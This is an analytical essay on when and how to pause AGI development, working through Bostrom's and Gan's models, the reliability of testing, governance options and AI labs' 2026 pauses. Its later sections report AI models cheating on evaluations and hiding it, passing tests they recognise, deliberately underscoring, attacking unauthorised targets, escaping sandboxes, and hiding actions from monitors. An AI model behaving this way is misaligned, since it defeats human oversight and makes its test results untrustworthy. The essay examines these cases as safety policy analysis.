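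How fast safety research becomes more productive also matters. In Gan's model, a tripling of productivity over the whole transition isn't enough to favour a year-long late pause unless early knowledge also fades. A sudden jump when AGI arrives, as Bostrom expects, might be enough, but productivity in the model rises smoothly. Researchers could get some evidence before AGI arrives by repeating the same kind of safety project with each new generation of models and comparing how much progress they make.

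Researchers can more easily test how well early knowledge transfers, by applying a safety technique developed on one generation of models to the next and checking whether it still works. Chen and colleagues successfully applied methods to somewhat larger models, which is mildly encouraging for an early pause, but a system that can deceive its testers might defeat methods that worked on every earlier model.

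The danger of keeping the system during the pause probably matters most. At the end of Gan's scenario, the state hazard is 0.60 a month, so keeping the final system running for one month would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. In Bostrom's main model, keeping the system carries no such risk. Even a small danger would shorten his pause considerably. If the risk at launch starts at 50 percent and the reluctance to gamble is left out, the best pause in his model falls from 1.3 years to about four months when the waiting AGI has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a catastrophe. Gan's systems reach that level in the tenth month.

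Gan's figure is for a system that people are using, whereas Bostrom would hold the AGI back from general deployment, which should make it less dangerous. But a system that is held back can still be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Switching the system off or isolating it almost completely would reduce the danger further, but researchers would then lose much of the burst, because they have to run the system to test it and give it real work if it is to assist them.

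## Knowing when to start and when to stop

A late pause works only if somebody recognises the capability threshold before developers pass it. Gan's 18-month scenario leaves little time for that. Capability, which he scales from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, doesn't reach 0.5 until month 15.1. The other half of the increase takes only the last three months, which contain three quarters of the total hazard.

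### How narrow the window is

The table uses Gan's formulas to show the scenario over time. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe if the year-long pause described in the previous section starts in that row's month. Without a pause, the probability is 75 percent.

| Month | Capability | Share of total hazard already past | Probability of catastrophe with a pause starting then |
|---|---|---|---|
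| 0 | 0 | 0% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 3% | 19% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 11% | 31% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 24% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 34% | 63% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 52% | 81% |

By month 12, two thirds of the time has passed, but capability has moved less than a third of the way along the scale. Someone who expected progress to continue at that pace would think the end of the scale was more than two years away, but it is only six months away. Nearly half of the total hazard comes in the final month.

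The later people plan to start the pause, the more precisely they need to measure capability. Starting in month 6 instead of month 0 raises the final risk by only four percentage points, but starting in month 16 instead of month 15 raises it by 13, and by month 17 a pause does more harm than good.

Decisions also take time. At full speed, the hazard passes the monthly ceiling in Gan's main scenario at month 13.1. If it took three months to measure the systems, agree on what the results mean and stop the work, the warning would have to come in month 10, when capability is only 0.21.

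The window is this narrow partly because Gan assumes that AI greatly speeds up its own development. By the end of his scenario, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast as at the start. If AI gave no such help, but computing power grew as before and the transition still took 18 months, capability would reach 0.5 in month 11.2. That would leave nearly seven months for the upper half instead of three. Measuring how much AI is already speeding up AI research would therefore help people estimate how much warning they will get.

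### What current measurements can tell

One widely used measure of AI progress is the *50 percent time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time, not how long the system can keep running.

The nonprofit research group that produces these estimates is running out of hard enough tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, the group found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. The group considers readings above 16 hours unreliable.

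In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, so the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

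METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

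These differences matter a great deal for timing a pause. Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes about 4.6 doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, that would take 18 months, as long as Gan's whole transition. Even the confidence interval for the standard method spans three doublings, or a year at that rate.

Even a precise time horizon would not show how far away the threshold is, because nobody knows what horizon a system needs to serve as AGI, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for many jobs. Harder tests would help for a while, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to track progress. Anthropic gives the example of a test in which AI systems reproduce published research results. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated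 the test fifteen months later.

Anthropic also argues that public tests cannot measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that doing so requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, it said that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

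That is a rapid rise, but the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the speed of research. Suppose AI did its share of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest. With a share of 26 percent, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. It would be twice as fast at 50 percent, four times as fast at 75 percent and ten times as fast at 90 percent. The share could rise for a long time with little effect on speed, and then an equal rise could have a very large effect. This calculation is crude, because people have to check the AI's work and AI may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. But it shows why an index of 26 percent doesn't mean developers are a quarter of the way to the threshold.

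A government can use these measurements to see that AI is advancing quickly, but not to determine whether the last three months of Gan's scenario are about to begin. Gan assumes that a regulator enforcing a ceiling can measure hazard, and acknowledges that this is an idealisation.

### Stopping too early or too late

A LessWrong reader replying to Bostrom compared developing quickly and pausing late to speeding towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. When measurements are this poor, the obvious response is to pause earlier.

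A small safety margin is worth having close to the threshold. Suppose developers lengthen the pause by stopping a month before they think they need to. About 5 million people, or 0.06 percent of the world's population, would die during the extra month, and advanced AI would not have saved all of them. In the table above, starting the pause in month 16 instead of month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 13 percentage points. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent instead of 75, starting that month late would still add about one point. A catastrophe in Gan's sense might not kill everyone, but both increases are so much larger than 0.06 percent that the extra month still seems worthwhile.

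Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help. One LessWrong reader replied that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but is unlikely to be true of one in 2026. The reader is probably right that people would take danger from today's systems more seriously, but they could still lose patience if the pause ended without any visible sign that it had been necessary.

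A false alarm can also use up the lead. If a country is a year ahead of its closest rival and spends that year on a pause well before the threshold, it may have no time left for another. How much it loses depends on whether the safety research done in the first pause still works on later systems. If most of that research becomes obsolete, the country reaches the dangerous months with no lead and little protection.

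Officials therefore have a reason to act on an early, recognisable sign, such as AI taking over nearly all software engineering, instead of waiting for a precise reading near the end. In Gan's scenario, that sign appears at month 0. Even in his case most favourable to waiting, a year-long pause that starts then reduces risk by only 3.1 percentage points less than one that starts at the best time. Officials who acted several years earlier could not rely on this result.

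### How a test changes the estimated risk

Somebody has to decide when to end a pause. In the models discussed so far, developers know the initial risk and can calculate the launch date in advance. Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it.

In this model, the chance that launching the system causes a catastrophe starts at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Developers consider all seven levels equally likely, so the average risk is 50 percent. Safety research gradually lowers the risk, whatever its starting level, and developers run a new test each time research has cut the risk by 20 percent since the last test. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with an 80 percent risk has an 80 percent chance of failing.

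After each result, developers update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability they give to level $i$ and $r_i$ the risk at that level. If the system passes, the new probability is

$$\pi_i'=\frac{\pi_i(1-r_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j(1-r_j)}.$$

If it fails, $r$ replaces $1-r$ in both places. The table works through one test, leaving out the safety progress that happens before it.

| Risk level | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
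|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 28.3% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| **Average risk** | **50%** | **20%** | **80%** |

The first result makes a big difference because the developers start out knowing almost nothing. Later results add less. A second pass lowers the average from 20 percent to 12, and a third lowers it to 9. A failure after the first pass would instead bring it back to 50.

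Bostrom notes that such tests are good at exposing terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Even ten passes in a row would favour the lower figure by only about three to one. They are far too weak for anyone who wants the risk below 1 percent before launch.

### A rule instead of a date

With tests, developers choose a rule for what to do after each result instead of choosing the best launch date in advance. Bostrom calculates the best rule by working backwards from the end of a long series of decisions. At each decision, developers compare the value of launching now with the value of waiting for safer technology and another test result.

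Suppose AGI exists today, its developers have no idea how dangerous it is, and safety research follows the stages described earlier: a burst, a fast year, five slower years and a long tail. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the first four tests come after about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years. If the system passes the first two, its estimated risk at the end of the fast year is about 11 percent. For people alive today, waiting longer stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to just under 30 percent, so the developers should launch. If the system fails both tests, its estimated risk is about 46 percent and they should keep working.

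The table gives Bostrom's average waits after AGI arrives for different levels of true initial risk, which the developers don't know. In the second row, five years of safety work have lowered the risk before AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years | 8.6 years | 8.9 years |
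| 5 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 4.7 years | 5.3 years | 5.5 years |

Without tests, developers in the first row should launch after 3.9 years whatever the true risk. That is much longer than a fairly safe system needs, yet a system that started with a 99 percent risk would still have a 45 percent risk at launch. With tests, they launch the safest systems about two and a half years sooner and hold back the most dangerous ones for five years longer on average. The risk of those dangerous systems still falls only to roughly 38 percent, because by then researchers are making very slow progress on removing the dangers that tests reveal.

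Bostrom also compares the results with and without tests, averaged over all seven risk levels. The first column gives the percentage of the remaining risk that research removes each year before AGI arrives and during the slower years of the pause.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected value |
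|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| AGI now, 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| AGI in 5 years, 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| AGI in 20 years, 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario, though sometimes by allowing an earlier launch rather than a safer one. In the second row, developers launch two years sooner at a slightly higher average risk. In the third, they wait twice as long and reduce the risk by nearly a quarter.

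The gains are small partly because the tests are weak and rare. Suppose a perfect test revealed the true risk on the first day. Bostrom's figures for developers who know the risk give an average wait of 3.1 years in the first row and an average risk of 21.7 percent, both lower than without tests. Compared with the weak tests, a perfect one would mostly save time. Bostrom adds that tests might be more valuable in reality because they could show researchers what to fix. But tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

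### Systems that recognise a test

Bostrom's calculation assumes that dangerous systems would fail tests as often as they would cause a catastrophe. But a system that can tell it is being tested might behave well until launch, so the tests would be least reliable for the systems developers most need to catch.

Suppose a system that would otherwise fail a test recognises it half the time and then behaves well. In the worked example, a pass then lowers the average risk from 50 percent to 40, rather than to 20 as it would if the system never recognised the test. If the system recognises nine tests in ten, a pass lowers the risk only to 48 percent. A failure still raises the estimate to 80 percent in both cases.

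The result is worse if only the most dangerous systems can always pass the tests. Suppose systems at the three highest risk levels do so, while the others behave as Bostrom assumes. A pass then slightly raises the average risk, to 51 percent. After three passes, the risk is 54 percent, but developers who trusted the tests would estimate it at 9 percent and might launch.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model in METR's evaluation. It exploited flaws in the test setup, extracted answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. The model was trying to score better on software tasks, which is different from hiding an intention to escape control, and it was not an especially skilful deceiver, since the testers caught it. Its behaviour still gives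 some reason to worry, because the testers could no longer trust its score and a more capable system might leave fewer traces.

A model could also deliberately score low on a test, which would delay a pause that developers had agreed to start at a certain score. A model that cheated to score higher would trigger the pause too soon. Adding a safety margin corrects for only one of these errors.

A pause would give researchers time to make tests look more like ordinary work, check for signs that the system has recognised a test, and study the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Until they know how often a dangerous system would pass, they should treat a failure as a strong reason to keep waiting and a pass as a much weaker reason to launch.

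## Who could pause, for how long, and what could go wrong

A pause needs somebody who can stop the leading developers and will later let them start again. A company can stop its own work, a government can stop every company in its country, and several governments can agree to stop the companies in all their countries. How long each could sustain a pause depends mostly on who would still be developing advanced AI outside it.

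### Three ways to pause

A company that pauses alone uses up its lead over its closest rival, which may be another company in the same country, only weeks or months behind. This kind of pause is the quickest to start and the easiest to abandon because nobody else has to agree to it.

A government moratorium stops domestic rivals too, leaving only foreign ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies depend heavily on American work. They use algorithms discovered in the United States and distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones. Without new American models to copy, they would advance more slowly. The group therefore expects a purely American slowdown to gain about a year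 at most.

Theft could make America's lead much shorter than it looks. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal the system soon afterwards. The group thinks that slowing capability research while rushing to improve security could increase the American lead at the most dangerous stage.

An international agreement could last for years, possibly decades, because the main rivals would be part of it. It would take longer to set up, since governments would have to agree on inspectors and on verification methods that another state couldn't defeat. Without preparation, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while. They would also have to worry about "dark compute", unmonitored chips outside the agreement. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an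 open letter asking the American government to support work on the tools such an agreement would need.

| Who pauses | Likely length | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Weeks or months | The company's own decision, or pressure from a rival |
| The government of the leading country | Up to about a year | Expiry, repeal, or a foreign rival catching up |
| The leading countries together | Years, possibly decades | Conditions agreed in advance, or collapse |

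A domestic moratorium might grow into an international one. The AI Futures Project hopes China would slow down too, because China also wants AI development to be safe. If China didn't, American companies could speed up again before losing their lead. That plan requires American officials to know how close China is, which may be even harder than measuring their own companies' progress.

### Four rules for slowing companies down

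The AI Futures Project has proposed four rules a government could use. The government would start with the easiest and move towards rules that work better but take more preparation, using only one of the middle two rules in the table.

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to the most capable models | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
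| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety research | Companies could pass off capability research as safety research |
| Require older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap the risk | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Somebody has to estimate the risk |

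The group thinks the American government could impose the simple pause almost immediately. It regards the pause as a stopgap until officials can enforce a rule that lets companies resume training.

Requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research raises Belrose's problem of separating that research from capability research. The group would make companies publish the results of the safety work and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to make its models more capable would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might avoid testing their best models this way, for fear of revealing how the models work. The group would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it only if the arrangement produced useful safety research.

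Requiring developers to use older models for AI research would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also usually get a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

The group prefers the risk cap because it rewards companies for becoming safer, whether or not they slow down. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A cap of 1 percent a month would also be far more permissive than American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

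### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

Gan works out when a government can guarantee both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. In his scenario, the cap on hazard is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

The last system is the hardest to bring under the cap. Without any safety research, running it would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times before the system arrives. At the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's estimates, each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, for a total of 17.2 months.

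Development can last 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. Less productive research would stretch the 17.2 months, and the time runs out when productivity falls to

$$\frac{17.2}{18+12}\approx 0.57$$

of the fitted value. Below that, no rule can keep both the cap and the limit on delay.

Meeting this minimum may not be enough, because a company also needs computing power to develop the final system. Gan therefore tests a plan in which the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original full-speed development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the company puts the rest into safety. An ordinary year-long pause differs because safety research returns to its usual small share afterwards, so it fails the same cap.

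Learning first in this way works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither identify a plan that works nor show that none exists.

Under the plan, customers would get no AI services for the first 30 months. They would lose only 13 percent of the five-year value of those services, because most of that value comes later, when the models are better and computing power is more plentiful. But a company would have to keep doubling its computing power every six months during those 30 months without selling access to its models, and it's hard to see who would pay for that. Gan's model doesn't address this funding problem because it assumes that computing power grows whatever the rule.

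Better research would make the plan much more realistic. If research productivity reaches the fitted value, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of learning. The company then gives 39 percent of its computing power to customers, 40 percent to safety research and 21 percent to capability research. The chance of catastrophe is again 8 percent, but customers lose only 4.1 percent of the value over five years, though they still lose about half the value of the first two.

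The length of the lead also matters. The table shows what Gan's formulas give for other limits on delay, with the same cap on hazard. It lists productivity as a multiple of his fitted value.

| Permitted delay | Productivity that any plan needs | Productivity at which learning first works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 2 years | 0.41 | 0.48 |
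| 5 years | 0.22 | 0.26 |

If China could catch up in four months, learning first would work only if research were slightly more productive than Gan's fitted value, which is probably already too high for research alone. If an agreement allowed five years of delay, learning first could work with research about a quarter as productive.

All of these figures assume that early safety knowledge keeps its full value for later systems. If half of it is lost, learning first for a year works only if research is more productive than the fitted value. The cap alone also gives little protection. A hazard that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than at full speed. Gan's plan does much better because the hazard stays below the cap until the very end.

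A government that doesn't know how productive safety research is may therefore have to choose between capping the risk and limiting the delay. If it enforces the risk cap by slowing development, the delay grows to 25 months when research is half as productive as the fitted value, and to 52 months when it is a quarter as productive. If it instead fixes each company's shares of computing power, it knows how long the delay will be but not how much risk will remain.

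### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026. Several of these pauses involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| When | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | OpenAI | Internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks |
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | OpenAI | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use the internet |
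| For two weeks, announced August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| For several weeks, announced August 31 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and cyber evaluations with outside parties |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models |

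The earliest of these pauses shows what developers can learn from using a finished system. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's usual tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. This supports Bostrom's view that having the real system helps researchers, but it also means that OpenAI's earlier tests weren't good enough.

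OpenAI spent its August pause tightening security and extending its monitoring, while smaller training runs continued throughout. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI tried to protect the work that a pause is supposed to make time for by moving safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first.

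The immediate worry was Astra, a model that OpenAI suspected had dangerous hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to publicly slow a model specifically because of cyber risk. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion in *Path to Astra* (2026), four days after restarting its largest run. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step.

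OpenAI released the model two days later. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. If he was right, this was the time for Bostrom's late pause. OpenAI had paused for weeks, but in Bostrom's analysis the optimal pause is often a year or more.

The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws to escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training on October 1, after 11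 days. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders had less reason to be confident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI had decided for itself what it needed to fix and when it had done enough.

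Companies can evidently stop some of their work at short notice and start again, and these pauses led to real repairs. Nobody knows how much the pauses lowered the chance of catastrophe. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks targets it has no permission to touch. In the clearest comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that the pause caused the improvement, and passing one test for a known failure is weak evidence about unknown ones.

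The pauses were also very short. Even at Gan's fitted rate, 11 days of ordinary safety research would remove only about 3 percent of the later hazard.

### If rivals continue

The most common objection to pausing is that someone less careful will build advanced AI first. Whether that makes a pause harmful depends on how much less careful they are and how likely they are to overtake the developers who pause.

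In the AI Futures Project's example, a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent if the United States keeps its lead. Assuming the risk would be 90 percent if China overtook, the pause would still lower the overall risk as long as the chance of being overtaken was below 70 percent. If China's risk were instead 75 percent, the same as the United States' without a pause, being overtaken would erase the benefit of the pause but leave the risk no higher than without one.

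That calculation leaves out who would control advanced AI if its development went well, which is a major concern for governments. An American official might reject a pause that made Chinese dominance more likely, even if it also made the world safer. The official could still support a short pause that ended before the United States lost its lead.

The objection is much stronger against a company acting alone, because its competitors could reach the same capability on schedule. Pausing alone can stop the company's own systems from doing harm, but does little to delay the arrival of the dangerous level of capability. The AI Futures Project thinks companies could slow down together, without a government, if they all trusted the same risk assessments. Each could slow a little in response to the others, though a single defector might cause them all to start racing again.

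### Stored computing power and better algorithms

Chip factories would keep making chips during a pause, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms unless the pause covered that work too. When development resumed, it could go much faster than before. The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and fears that the collapse of an international agreement could set off a very fast transition.

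The table uses Gan's formulas to estimate how long his 18-month transition would take after a pause at the start, if computing power kept doubling every six months and companies again used half of it for capability research.

| Length of the pause | Time needed after it ends |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month |

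A one-year pause would delay the final system by only about five months. After a five-year pause, companies would get from the paused level of AI to the final system in a month, leaving very little time to notice a problem and respond. Computing power might grow more slowly during a real pause, because companies would have less reason to buy chips for training. But these estimates leave out better algorithms, which would speed up progress further.

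In Gan's model, this catching up can make a pause safer, but only if hurrying doesn't make each advance more dangerous. It would be unwise to assume it doesn't when the advance takes weeks, because much of safety work is looking at what went wrong and trying again.

The remedy is to limit the speed of development after the pause as well as during it. Gan's plan would hold capability research to an eighth of computing power after a one-year pause. After a three-year pause, the equivalent limit would be 0.8 percent. That would be hard to enforce, because a company that secretly used 5 percent would advance about two and a half times as fast as allowed. So a long pause requires either preventing some of the computing power from accumulating or continuing strict inspections long after development resumes.

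### Work that moves to the military

A moratorium on advanced AI development by companies might leave the armed forces and intelligence agencies free to continue it. They could hire the companies' engineers and take over their data centres. The work would then continue with less outside scrutiny, and rival governments would have good reason to suspect that it threatened them.

Large training runs are harder to hide. Astra's training used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios, and Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect large-scale computing and distinguish training from serving customers. Those methods could expose a secret project, but somebody needs the authority to inspect it. A government's promise alone is unlikely to convince its rivals that it has stopped its own military programme.

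An American moratorium would have to cover government work explicitly, and China might still not believe that this work had stopped. An international agreement with foreign inspections could deal with this problem better, if the militaries accepted the inspections. A short pause gives a government less time to build a separate programme, although the government could put an existing company under military contract almost at once.

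### Pausing too early

Bostrom worries that a premature pause would discredit later ones. One response is to prepare for a pause without starting one yet. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their ability to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear.

The AI Futures Project also wants governments to prepare, but it sees a danger in planning to wait. Officials may change their minds, or may not agree that AI can automate coding until it has passed a more dangerous stage. The project's members all favour aggressive slowing once AI can roughly automate coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether to start now. As a compromise, they recommend trying moderate measures immediately, such as a rule reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing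 power for safety research, because this would give officials practice and make later action easier.

Moderate trials seem a sensible answer to both worries, since they use up little of the lead or of the public's patience. It is also somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's pause in August 2026 didn't stop it from pausing again in September. But each of those pauses followed an incident or a warning about a particular model, so we can't infer from them whether the public would tolerate a second precautionary pause if the first had found nothing.

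### A temporary stop that becomes permanent

A government that allowed development to resume would take the blame for any catastrophe that followed. If it extended the pause instead, hardly anyone would blame it for the deaths of people whom advanced AI might have saved, because nobody could identify them. A moratorium would also create agencies whose staff had reasons to keep it going, while the companies and engineers who wanted it to end might have moved on to other work. An international agreement would be even harder to end, because of the same features that stop it from collapsing.

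Even a modest chance that a short pause becomes permanent can outweigh its benefits. In the basic example with a 50 percent initial risk of catastrophe, a one-year pause raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 750, but a permanent stop cuts it to 40. The pause is therefore worse than an immediate launch if it has more than about a 7 percent chance of becoming permanent. That threshold rises to about 24 percent for a 9.4-year pause, the best length in that example. People who think catastrophe is almost certain have less reason to worry about permanence, because at a 99 percent risk, launching now gives an average of 14 years, compared with 40 for a permanent stop.

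The obvious protection against a pause that lasts too long is a date on which it ends unless officials renew it. Those who want to extend the pause then have to make their case again. A legislature could still keep renewing it indefinitely, but it would have to do so in public. A known end date might also make people more patient, and it would give engineers less reason to move to secret projects.

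A fixed end date would also worsen the problem of stored computing power. Companies could buy chips and prepare training runs during the pause, then all start at once when it ended. A foreign rival would know exactly how long it had to catch up. Because the date would not depend on test results, a company could be free to release a system that had just failed every test.

These problems call for different end dates for different kinds of pause. A company would do better to publish its conditions for resuming and let outsiders check them, since its rivals already limit how long it can wait. A national moratorium needs to expire before the country's lead would run out, with permission to end sooner if a rival gets close. An international agreement would release the most computing power when it ended, and it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Its end date should therefore force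 a decision about whether to continue the pause, and any decision to resume development should include a limit on how fast companies can proceed.
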